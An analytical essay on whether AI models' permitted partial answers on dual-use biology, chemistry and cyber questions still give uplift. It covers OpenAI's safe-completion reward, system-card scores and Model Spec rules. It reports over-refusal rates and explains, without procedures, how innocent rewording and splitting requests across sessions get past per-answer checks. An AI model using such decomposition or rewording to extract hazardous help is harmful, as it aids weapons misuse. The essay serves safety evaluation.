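# Do safe partial answers from AI models leak hazardous capability in biology, chemistry and cyber security?

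## What a partial answer is, and what it would mean for it to leak

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, write text in reply to requests. Developers train them to withhold help with serious harm, above all with biological and chemical weapons and with attacks on computer systems. Much of the knowledge in these fields is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A hospital laboratory and a would-be poisoner may want to understand the same substance, and an engineer who repairs a software flaw has to know how an intruder would exploit it. OpenAI's earlier models either answered such questions in full or declined. With GPT-5, in August 2025, the company introduced safe completion, in which the model helps as far as the safety policy allows and leaves out the rest. It is an open question whether these partial answers, alone or combined, still help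 someone to cause harm.

Locksmiths face a small version of the same problem. Suppose a customer asks how burglars get past a common type of front-door lock. The locksmith explains that the design depends on one soft part, that the part wears, and that a worn lock gives little protection, but does not show how to open one. An honest customer now knows enough to replace the lock. A dishonest one has learnt less than he wanted, but he now knows which locks to target and which part to read up on. Whether this helps him depends on what he could have found on the internet the same evening, and on whether he has the patience and manual skill to supply the rest.

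### Refusals, partial answers and full answers

A partial answer gives some of the help requested but withholds the actionable detail, meaning the steps, quantities, conditions, troubleshooting or working code that a person needs in order to act. A full answer includes that detail, and a refusal gives none of the help requested. Partial answers can be high-level or reframed. A high-level answer stays on the question asked but offers only concepts, principles or an overview, like the locksmith's remark about the soft part. A reframed answer replaces the requested task with a safer one and gives concrete help with that, as a locksmith would by explaining step by step how to fit a better lock.

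*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to dual-use questions into these four classes. It separates high-level answers from reframed ones because they can leak in different ways. A high-level answer still concerns the risky task, so it can expose a mechanism or a weak point even when it contains no procedure. The detail in a reframed answer concerns something else, and is dangerous only if it also applies to the risky task.

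Real replies often mix the classes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a technical question about setting off fireworks, which could come from a display organiser or someone building a bomb. GPT-5's reply was part refusal, part high-level answer and part reframing: it declined to give the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft questions for the supplier. An older OpenAI model, o3, had answered the same question with full calculations.

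Researchers disagree about whether partial answers count as refusal or compliance. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of how users react to safeguards, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the term "partial compliance" for general information without actionable details, and count it as a kind of refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classes a reply as partial compliance if it delivers a recognisable part of the requested task, but not if its content differs from what the user requested. Under that rule, most high-level answers count as compliance and most reframed answers count as refusal.

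Many studies grade each reply as either compliance or refusal, but they draw the line in different places. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts any attempt to provide the information, direct or indirect, as compliance. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it avoids the harmful information, even if it offers explanations or other help. The same vague but relevant overview could count as compliance in the first study and refusal in the second, so refusal rates from different papers are poor evidence about partial answers.

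### Uplift, and the comparison it needs

Uplift is the rise in a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with what that person could do without the model. As a formula:

uplift = (chance of success with the model and public sources) − (chance of success with public sources alone)

Uplift is easy to overstate if the baseline is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers and a harmless task, that a hundred hobbyists each have a month to repair an antique clock. With no help, 5 succeed. With a search engine and textbooks, 30 do. When they also have a model that gives only partial answers, 34 do. The uplift from partial answers is 4 percentage points, the difference between 34 and 30. Comparing 34 with 5 would give 29 points, but 25 of those come from the search engine and textbooks. Now suppose that a model giving full answers would raise the number to 60, an uplift of 30 points. Withholding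 the detail removes 26 of those points, and the leak is the 4 that remain.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift relative to public tools alone, and its comparison group plans with an ordinary search engine (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The baseline matters because it limits how much uplift a study can measure. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without any AI system completed most of the laboratory protocol. If 80% of people can do a task unaided, a model can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, so a small measured effect may be due more to the task being easy than to the model being safe.

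An AI answer can give uplift over a baseline that includes the internet even when the information is already online. That information may be scattered across a hundred documents, half of them wrong, in a vocabulary the reader does not know. According to an international scientific review of AI safety quoted by the security association ASIS, AI systems can lower the barrier of expertise by combining and interpreting material that is already public and by fitting advice to a particular purpose. "You could have found that on the internet" is therefore an argument about the size of the second term in the formula, which has to be measured.

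*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses the growth in the number of attacks as a ratio rather than a difference, dividing the number with AI by the number without. The two measures can give very different impressions. If a person's chance of success goes from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the difference is 0.02 percentage points and the ratio is three. That rise would hardly matter for petty crime, but it might matter a good deal for an act that could kill thousands, if many people were trying.

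*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement, whereas access to a model may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. A partial answer that sends a novice in the wrong direction, for example, has negative uplift.

How much a partial answer helps also depends on who receives it. A beginner may be unable to use a general principle, and a specialist may have known it for years, so high-level answers probably most help people in between, who have enough training to fill a gap but not enough to find it. Gupta and colleagues recruit from roughly this group. Their chemistry participants, for example, had to have taken at least one college-level course but not finished a degree. This is a guess about partial answers, though, and even for AI help in general, the *International AI Safety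 Report 2026* (2026), the review that ASIS quotes, describes a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly empower novices or people who already have expertise.

A partial answer leaks if it complies with the developer's safety policy but still gives uplift. A set of answers leaks if each complies with the policy but together they give uplift. By this definition a leak can be trivial, and a developer may knowingly accept a small one because students and engineers need the answer. Safety frameworks, in which developers state which risks they will not accept, tend to refer to "material" uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one of them for not specifying how much uplift is material.

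### How a permitted answer could help

A partial answer leaks most plainly when it points to the right approach. Someone who does not know which of several methods suits their purpose benefits from being told, even without further detail. They can also search for the method by name and find the rest in textbooks.

An answer can also narrow the search without naming the solution. In the clock example, suppose the fault has twenty possible causes, all equally likely, and each takes two weeks to test. Finding the right one takes 10.5 tests on average, or 21 weeks. A general remark that rules out fifteen causes, without giving any instructions, cuts the average to 3 tests, or 6 weeks. A hobbyist who would give up after ten weeks has time for five tests, so the remark raises the chance of success from one in four to certainty. Saving time can therefore let people succeed who would otherwise have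 stopped. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models risk along these lines, by estimating how long a harmful project would take a novice and how many novices would be willing to work that long.

Correcting a mistake may be the hardest kind of help to recognise, because a correction can be so short. "That would not work, for this reason" contains no recipe, but it may be more useful than one to a person whose plan is nearly sound. A grader who reads the correction without the plan has little basis for judging how much it helps. Gupta and colleagues measure this kind of help separately. One of their groups makes a plan without the model on the first day and revises it with the model on the second. They call the gain from revising with the model "revisionist uplift", and the gain from having the model while making a plan from nothing "generative uplift".

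Finally, an answer can leak capability when combined with others. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that individually permissible answers can together reveal what a model would have refused to tell, and that checking one answer at a time does not catch this. Unlike in the other three ways, no single answer has to give noticeable uplift.

### Application failures and line failures

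Suppose the locksmith's shop has a rule that staff may explain how locks fail but may not show anyone how to open one. If an apprentice demonstrates on the counter anyway, that is an application failure, and the remedy is to train him. If another apprentice follows the rule exactly and what he says helps a customer break into a house, that is a line failure. More training would not help, because the fault, if there is one, is in where the shop drew the line.

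For a language model, an application failure is an answer containing detail that the developer's policy rules out. A line failure is an answer that follows the policy but still gives uplift. Only a line failure counts as a leak here. News that a model "gave dangerous information" could refer to either kind of failure.

Published results seldom show whether a harmful answer broke the policy or was allowed by it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's research paper on the method, counts an answer as safe when an automated grader finds no policy violation. A line failure, in which the policy itself permits a harmful answer, therefore scores as safe. Another grader rates the severity of harm without seeing the policy and could in principle identify such answers, but the paper breaks down severity only for answers already labelled unsafe.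 The human reviewers did not see the policy either, so when they rated an answer unsafe, the model may have broken the policy, or the reviewers may have objected to something the policy allows.

The policy's wording adds to the confusion. Yuan and colleagues state its central test as "meaningful facilitation", which means that a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. If the test were applied literally, any answer that gave material uplift would break the policy, and a material line failure could not occur. In practice, somebody has to turn the test into rules about text, and those rules permit high-level summaries. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of what is commonly known about car thieves' methods. A grader can see whether an answer is a broad overview, but not whether it lowered a barrier, because that depends on a reader the grader never meets.

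Independent researchers have the opposite problem. Uppaal and colleagues divide unsafe answers into those where the model did not recognise that a question called for restraint and those where it did recognise this when asked separately, but gave the unsafe detail anyway. Both are close to application failure. But their graders score harm rather than compliance with any company's policy, so a developer may have intended some of the answers they mark unsafe. To separate the two failures, someone would have to judge each answer against the full policy, judge how useful it is for causing harm regardless of the policy, and publish how the two judgements overlap.

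### What each kind of evidence can show

Graded answers make up a large part of the evidence. Testers put a fixed set of questions to a model, and a person or another model scores the replies. The method is cheap and compares models well, but it measures only text. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that a benchmark without human participants cannot establish how access to a model affects human performance. A theoretical proof can show that, under stated assumptions, no check on single answers will stop someone from accumulating information across many answers, but it cannot show how often anyone would do so. Tests that gather answers over many conversations can measure the information gained, but having that information is still well short of carrying out a harmful act.

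Only trials with people measure uplift directly, by giving some participants the model and comparing them with others who have only public sources. These trials are rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit them to plans on paper or harmless stand-in tasks. Participants in the comparison group may also secretly use AI, which hides part of any effect. A trial that uses a helpful-only model, a version without safety training, measures what full answers add, so it gives at most a rough ceiling for what partial answers could add. To measure the leak from partial answers, a trial needs a group that receives them.

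Scientists have sometimes published a dangerous result and withheld the method. These cases involve real secrets and real readers, but a journal article, unlike an AI model, does not answer follow-up questions. Records of how people use AI systems show what they ask for and occasionally what they did afterwards. These records cannot show what the same people would have managed without the model, and they omit any misuse that nobody detected.

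## How models are trained to give partial answers, and the developer's own tests

OpenAI's earlier models either answered fully or refused, depending on whether the prompt suggested that the user meant harm. This approach fails when someone with a harmful purpose words a request innocently, and Yuan and colleagues use the fireworks question to show how easily that happens. When the question was worded like an engineering exercise, o3 treated it in its reasoning as a set of technical calculations and supplied them. When the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 classed the request as help with an explosive device and refused outright.

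Under safe completion, OpenAI grades the model's answer instead of judging the prompt, so innocent wording should no longer be enough to get the detail. Given the engineering version of the question, GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that the calculations could help someone build an explosive device, and settled on general guidance without numbers. Intent still matters only if a user openly states a wish to cause harm. Under the policy, the model should then refuse, even where it would give anyone else the same general information. Wording can still matter too, since Uppaal and colleagues found models that changed their behaviour under minor paraphrases.

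GPT-5 also offered a general circuit template that gives the structure of the calculation in symbols and leaves the user to fill in only the manufacturer's values. The offer is meant to help a display company, which can read those values off a data sheet. How much GPT-5 withholds from anyone else depends on how hard the values are to find.

### Learning from examples

OpenAI trains this behaviour in two stages, both adapted from deliberative alignment, the method it had used for o1 and o3. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating good answers.

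To make the examples, OpenAI takes a safety-related prompt and adds the written policy for that category of harm, with an instruction to consult it. A reasoning model then writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, followed by an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, judges the answers and removes examples with unsafe ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

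Under deliberative alignment, the attached instruction had the model decide whether to comply or refuse. The new instruction offers three response modes. The model answers directly when the request is harmless. When the policy restricts but does not forbid the content, the model gives what OpenAI calls a safe completion, which is high-level guidance that nobody could follow as a procedure. When it cannot safely meet even part of the request, it refuses with redirection, which means it declines, briefly says why and suggests something else.

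In one published training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in a bag. In its reasoning, the model classifies this as a request for actionable help with theft, which the policy forbids. It refuses, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds, but gives no information about how shops detect theft, even in general terms.

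OpenAI uses "safe completion" for both the middle mode and the whole training method, which can mislead readers. Partial answers can come from either of the last two modes. High-level answers belong to the middle mode. A refusal with redirection becomes a reframed answer if the model goes on to give concrete help with the safer task.

### The reward

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, automated graders score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Yuan and colleagues use two scores, each between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for borderline and minor violations. The helpfulness score is h. The reward, r, is their product:

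r = h × s

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, a high score on one measure can't make up for a zero on the other. If OpenAI added them, a helpful but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) would score the same as a useless but harmless one (h = 0, s = 1). With multiplication, both get zero, while a fairly helpful, fully compliant answer (h = 0.6, s = 1) gets 0.6.

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering constructive alternatives. The helpfulness grader combines these into a single score, which is high if the answer does well on either. A model can therefore earn a good reward on a forbidden request by offering something useful and safe instead, which a reward for correct refusal alone would not encourage.

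### How much detail the reward favours

An invented example, not taken from OpenAI's paper, gives a rough idea of how far this reward pushes an answer into a risky subject. Let d be the amount of detail in an answer, from 0 for none to 1 for everything the user requested. Suppose helpfulness equals detail, so h = d, and the policy permits detail up to 0.5. Below that limit, the safety score s is 1, so more detail always earns a higher reward. Beyond it, the result depends on how steeply s falls. The table compares a steep penalty, s = 2 − 2d, with a gentle one, s = 1.5 − d.

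| Detail (d) | Safety score, steep | Reward, steep | Safety score, gentle | Reward, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 (policy limit) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the steep penalty, the best answer is at the limit and scores 0.50. With the gentle penalty, the best answer is at d = 0.75, well past the limit, and scores 0.56. Extra detail raises the score as long as it increases helpfulness by a larger percentage than it reduces safety. At the limit, one more hundredth of detail raises helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.51, a gain of 2%. The steep penalty lowers the safety score by 2%, which cancels the gain, while the gentle penalty lowers it by only 1%.

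A model trained with the gentle penalty would often break the policy slightly, which is an application failure. A model trained with the steep penalty would keep to the policy but go right up to the limit, because holding back would reduce its reward. Whether its answers leaked would depend on where OpenAI had put the limit. Yuan and colleagues give the end points of the real safety score and say that it penalizes worse violations more, but these details don't show whether it is closer to the gentle penalty or the steep one.

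The example so far ignores indirect helpfulness. Suppose the model could reframe its answer by offering a safer task instead, and the graders scored this 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward of 0.60 would beat both 0.50 and 0.56, so training would favour the reframed answer. If the graders scored it only 0.4 for helpfulness, partly answering the original question would earn a higher reward. The balance between high-level and reframed answers therefore depends partly on how highly the helpfulness grader scores alternatives, and a developer could shift it without changing the safety policy.

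The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe also scores each answer separately, so it does nothing to discourage a model from giving a user harmful information in parts across several conversations. The graders are given only the prompt and the model's final response, not what the same user learned in another conversation. In the example with the steep penalty, a single answer containing everything earns 0. Two answers in separate conversations, each at the limit and covering a different half of the task, earn 0.50 each, although together they contain just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, lists among the threats in cyber security a user who combines individually permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole.

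### OpenAI's tests in 2025

Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training using two pairs of models. The first was a controlled pair, built much like OpenAI's small o4-mini model. Both had the same architecture, underlying data and amount of safety training, but OpenAI trained one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The second pair was two OpenAI products, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. These also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so safety training may explain only part of any gap between them.

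The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic. Two thirds were about illicit activity, and the rest were about sexual content, hate and sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automated graders classed each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious based on its wording. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and scored the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

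GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The improvement was smaller in the controlled pair, where safe completion made answers safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. A gentle penalty like the one in the invented example would produce more small breaches and fewer large ones, but other things could too, and Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

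Another grader estimated the potential harm of each unsafe answer from the severity and likelihood of that harm. In both pairs, the failures of the safe-completion models tended to be less severe. The difference was large on a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, where a full answer could be highly actionable. The grader rated 3.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts as high harm and 11.0% as moderate, a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3.

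These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers, not of all answers. If, to use invented rates, 20% of o3's answers and 10% of GPT-5's were unsafe, about 8.5% of all o3's answers and 1.5% of all GPT-5's would carry moderate or high harm. GPT-5 actually did give fewer unsafe answers than o3 on the biological prompts, so the relative gap across all answers is wider than the published shares suggest. The harm levels are still a language model's estimates from text.

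The helpfulness scores bear more directly on leaks. On the biological prompts, the two controlled models broke the policy equally often, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The scale makes it hard to tell what the extra help consisted of. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety education 2, an answer that partly addresses the question or offers good alternatives 3, and a full answer 4. A rise of half a point could mean that half the answers moved from bare refusal to safety education, which would leak almost nothing. It could also mean that a quarter of them moved from bare refusal to a partial answer about the risky subject, which might leak something. Some of the rise may have come from harmless questions, which OpenAI had mixed in to detect needless refusals.

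The same problem is worse for malicious prompts in the main test, where the controlled safe-completion model gained more than a point. Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to safety cautions, safe alternatives and relevant information that the policy permits. The cautions are presumably harmless, but any leak would be in the permitted information, and a single average does not separate the two.

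Safe completion can increase uplift by replacing refusals with partial answers, and reduce it by replacing full answers. Suppose a refusal-trained model answers 60 of 100 dual-use questions in full and refuses the rest, while a safe-completion model gives partial answers to all 100. If a partial answer helps a wrongdoer a tenth as much as a full one, the total help falls from 60 units to 10, even though the 40 questions that were refused now get some help. The total would rise only if a partial answer helped more than 60% as much as a full one. These figures are invented, but they suggest why the method could reduce harm on ambiguous requests even if every partial answer leaked a little. Older models usually refused openly malicious requests, so for those there are fewer full answers to replace and the added help matters more.

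OpenAI also had people check the results, using 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe or borderline safe, against 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%, and the rest were ties. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of answers safe or borderline safe with safe completion and 87% with refusal training, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by half between o3 and GPT-5, and by a third in the controlled pair.

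This supports the automated grades, at least where a careful general reader can see the danger. Yuan and colleagues describe the reviewers as having a strong record on knowledge work, which doesn't imply expertise in microbiology or computer intrusion. A reader without that expertise can recognise a recipe, but may well miss that one general sentence solves a problem a half-trained chemist has been stuck on for a month.

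Neither the reviewers nor the graders tried to use the answers, and the graders scored only the model's last reply in each conversation. The 2025 tests are good evidence that safe completion makes a model follow OpenAI's policy more closely on ambiguous requests and makes its failures less severe. They do not show what a person could do with one answer or with many combined.

### Biology and cyber scores in 2026

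OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the fast, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests for illicit advice in conversations with several exchanges. It attributed the improvement to safe completion. OpenAI has since published separate results for biology and cyber security, and these have not improved steadily.

The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), except the last row, which comes from the Astra card. GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of three GPT-5.6 models. The first column gives the share of answers to severe-risk prompts that did not break the policy, and the second gives the same share for dual-use prompts. The third gives the share of harmless prompts that the model did not needlessly refuse.

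| Model | Severe-risk biology | Dual-use biology | Harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.4 was safer on dual-use questions than the next two models, but it refused about 30% of harmless questions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about 1% of harmless questions but broke the policy on 8.9% of dual-use prompts, which OpenAI called a slight safety regression from GPT-5.5. Astra's dual-use failure rate was two thirds lower, at 3.0%, and it refused only slightly more harmless questions. Both cards report the same scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI probably used the same test for Astra, although it warns that its tests and graders change over time. The prompts include synthetic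 cases and some from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so a 3.0% failure rate does not mean that 3% of ordinary biology answers break the policy.

The "safe completion rate" in OpenAI's Astra card is the share of responses that the policy did not forbid, equivalent to the "not unsafe" score in the GPT-5.6 card's main safety tests. The newer name can mislead, because an outright refusal passes as well as a partial answer that follows the rules. A model that refused every dual-use biology prompt would score a perfect 1.000, and the biology table has no helpfulness score for those prompts that would show the difference. Astra's improvement could therefore reflect better partial answers, more refusals or a mixture.

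Scores for cyber security rose too. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives Sol 0.981 on prompts drawn from real use, compared with 0.964 for GPT-5.4 and 0.928 for GPT-5.5. On synthetic prompts, the models scored 0.998, 0.973 and 0.975, in the same order. For Astra, OpenAI also scored whole runs in which the model carries out a task with software tools. The scale went from 0 for clearly forbidden to 1 for safe and allowed. A run can contain many steps, so it is closer to how someone would use a model for hacking than a single reply is, but each score still covers only one session.

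Refusal remains part of the training. In a note published before Astra's release, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. OpenAI has also trained Astra with stricter boundaries that the company can switch on for users it considers high-risk. In biology, the stricter setting extends safe completion to a wider range of dual-use questions, and Astra scored 0.977 under it. In cyber security, the stricter setting rules out most dual-use tasks that the ordinary policy allows. Astra can therefore answer the same question fully, answer it partially or refuse it, depending on the user's account.

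In its biological threat model, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated troubleshooting tailored to their situation over many steps, and that frequent refusals and bans would get in the way. If this is right, a leak from one partial answer matters little, and the danger lies in a long series of them. One of the Astra tests uses persistent attackers who read the model's answers and change their approach over many turns. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. As OpenAI describes it, though, the test checks for unsafe responses, so the model would presumably pass if an attacker collected only permitted answers.

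An outside test with a different scoring rule gave lower figures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The Astra card reports that, on the same test, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

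SecureBio's test counts a soft refusal, in which the model replies without substantively answering, as a refusal. A high-level answer with real content would fail this test but could pass OpenAI's. Permitted partial answers may therefore explain some of the gap between SecureBio's 66% and OpenAI's score of 0.943 for severe-risk prompts, though the two tests also used different prompts. SecureBio notes that the answers its test does not count as refusals vary substantively in risk. The remaining 17% for Astra could range from textbook overviews to serious help.

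### Other developers and researchers

Other companies have pursued similar aims, though not necessarily with the same reward. Yuan and colleagues point to Anthropic, whose February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful. They see this as similar in spirit, since preferring the more helpful of two compliant answers also steers a model away from bare refusals. However, Anthropic did not explicitly combine direct helpfulness, indirect helpfulness and harm into one score.

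xAI's published tests take a different approach. For Grok 4, xAI (2025) measured the response rate, meaning how often the model answered queries that it should have refused. A measure like this gives a model no credit for a good partial answer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again assesses malicious use, along with dual-use capabilities in CBRN and cyber security. A company's choice of test is only weak evidence of how it trains, however, and a model trained to give partial answers could still sit a refusal test.

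Academic researchers have also tried to produce safe completions without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the internal signals of a trained model while it writes. The researchers worked mainly with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first compared internal activity on harmful prompts that the models refused and harmful prompts that the models answered, which gave a direction associated with refusing. They then compared bare refusals with refusals that explain the danger and suggest a safe alternative, which gave a direction associated with constructive replies. They removed from the second direction whatever it shared with the first, so that they could adjust the two separately.

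When a new prompt produces activity that points towards refusal, the method pushes the model along both directions at changing strengths. The push towards refusing starts at full strength, falls to half by a quarter of the maximum reply length and would reach zero at the end. The push towards alternatives starts at its base strength and would double over the same span. The model therefore declines first and then offers something useful, which is closer to refusal with redirection. The method has no real counterpart to OpenAI's middle mode, in which the model stays on the risky subject but speaks generally.

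Kwon and colleagues also report a "leakage rate", the proportion of alternatives that are judged unsafe. If a model offered an alternative in 80 of 100 replies and 4 of those were unsafe, the leakage rate would be 5%, and 76 replies would count as safe alternatives. This separates the content of the alternatives from the refusals around them, which OpenAI's combined helpfulness score does not. But the alternatives are classified by another language model, GPT-4o, based only on their text, so one that looks harmless but helps somebody cause harm would be counted as safe.

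## Where developers draw the line in biology, chemistry and cyber security

OpenAI trains its models to answer as fully as its policy allows, so how much the answers leak depends largely on where the policy sets the limit. The main public description of that limit is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition commits OpenAI to the principle that nobody should use its models to help create biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. It also promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy information that matters for safety. The two commitments can conflict, since a question about how a poison spreads may come from someone trying to avoid it.

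OpenAI has revised its Model Spec twice since August 2026, but the rules on dangerous information have probably changed little. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list August changes about teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits. In October the company reorganised the text around five values, including minimising harm, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes additions about context, human oversight and the side effects of a model's actions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the basic prohibitions unchanged and the document similar in practice overall.

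### The rule on dangerous information

OpenAI ranks its rules by who may change them. Neither a company that builds an app on the model nor a ChatGPT user can switch off a root-level rule. The rule on information hazards, meaning information that could help someone do serious harm, is at root level, so a user who explains that a question is for a history essay gets no exemption.

OpenAI's rule has two parts. First, the model must not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, could hurt people or damage property, or could lead to large-scale harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the rule prohibits "any steps", not only detailed ones, towards making, obtaining, magnifying or deploying them. Second, if information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts but leave out "detailed step-by-step instructions,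 calculations, or strategic insights" that could increase the risk.

"Strategic insights" is the broadest of these terms. Read strictly, the rule already forbids answers that point a wrongdoer to the right method. That reading is hard to apply because a good overview of almost any subject shows which methods matter.

OpenAI makes one exception, for material that the user supplies. The model may translate, summarise or reformat it, because OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material and the added risk is minimal. The model may not fill in missing parts, add dangerous detail or correct instructions meant for harm. OpenAI's reasoning is easier to accept for reformatting than for summarising, since picking out what matters in a long technical document is itself a kind of help.

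OpenAI's public text shows only part of where it draws the line. OpenAI also has detailed policies for particular subjects, and it notes that some of them contain the hazardous information the model is supposed to withhold. That is a good reason to keep them secret, but the secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to tell whether the model misapplied a policy or the policy itself drew the line in the wrong place.

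Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also guides them with written principles, which it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A tester can check an answer against a rule, but not against a virtue such as good judgement. But rules work badly in cases their writers did not foresee, and a one-line correction to somebody's plan could easily be such a case. The difference in style does not show which company's model would give a stranger more information.

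### What counts as meaningful facilitation

Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a request. Yuan and colleagues think this policy suited early models such as the first GPT-4, which did not reason before answering. They argue that it wastes the abilities of newer models, which can identify harmless information about a sensitive subject and provide it.

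Yuan and colleagues list four dimensions of the current test, meaningful facilitation: procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data, and ideation. They don't define each one, but the locksmith's shop can illustrate what they might cover. Procedural guidance would be showing a burglar how to open the lock step by step. Troubleshooting would be telling him why his first attempt failed. Disclosing sensitive data would be telling him which house in the street has a worn lock, and ideation would be suggesting that he try the garage instead of the front door.

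Of the four, only procedural guidance is usually long. The locksmith could give any of the others in one sentence, so the policy does cover short answers that can be dangerous.

Ideation is the hardest dimension to reconcile with what OpenAI allows. Under its policy, a request close to the threshold is "allowed (with restrictions)", and the model may offer high-level summaries or general best practices. But a summary of criminals' methods is a list of ideas. In the car-theft example, OpenAI deals with this by keeping the overview broad and limiting it to commonly known methods. In effect, OpenAI is claiming that the reader could have found the same list without the model.

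That is plausible for car theft, because newspapers describe the methods. In a specialised science, it is less clear who has to know something for it to count as commonly known. A technique may appear in every graduate textbook and still be unknown to a novice. An overview that names only the methods specialists take seriously can also save the reader a long search, even if it contains only public facts.

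### When the user states a harmful purpose

OpenAI says its models should refuse anyone who states a harmful purpose, even when the content is otherwise permitted. It gives the example of two users who ask for the volume of a spherical bomb. The first wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosive, so the model should refuse. The second asks only for the volume and shows no sign of wanting to build anything, so the model should calculate it and add a note about safety. In the first case, OpenAI also rejects the compromise of declining to help with the bomb but giving the formula for a sphere's volume.

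The formula is in school textbooks, so refusing to give it prevents almost no uplift. OpenAI's stated reason for refusing is that by helping, the model would implicitly endorse the crime. The rule also makes sense statistically, which may matter more to someone who cares only about consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overview raises a determined attacker's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. If one in a million ordinary askers is such an attacker, the average answer adds one chance in a billion of a successful attack. If one in a hundred of those who announce a harmful purpose is serious, the average answer to them adds one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times as much. The second group also has far fewer honest askers whose benefit could justify the risk.

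The rule stops only people who state a harmful purpose. When intent is unclear, the model should assume good faith, unless something else forbids the answer. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to help. Not asking loses little protection, because a dishonest user would lie, but it means that protection against users who don't state their purpose comes from limits on content.

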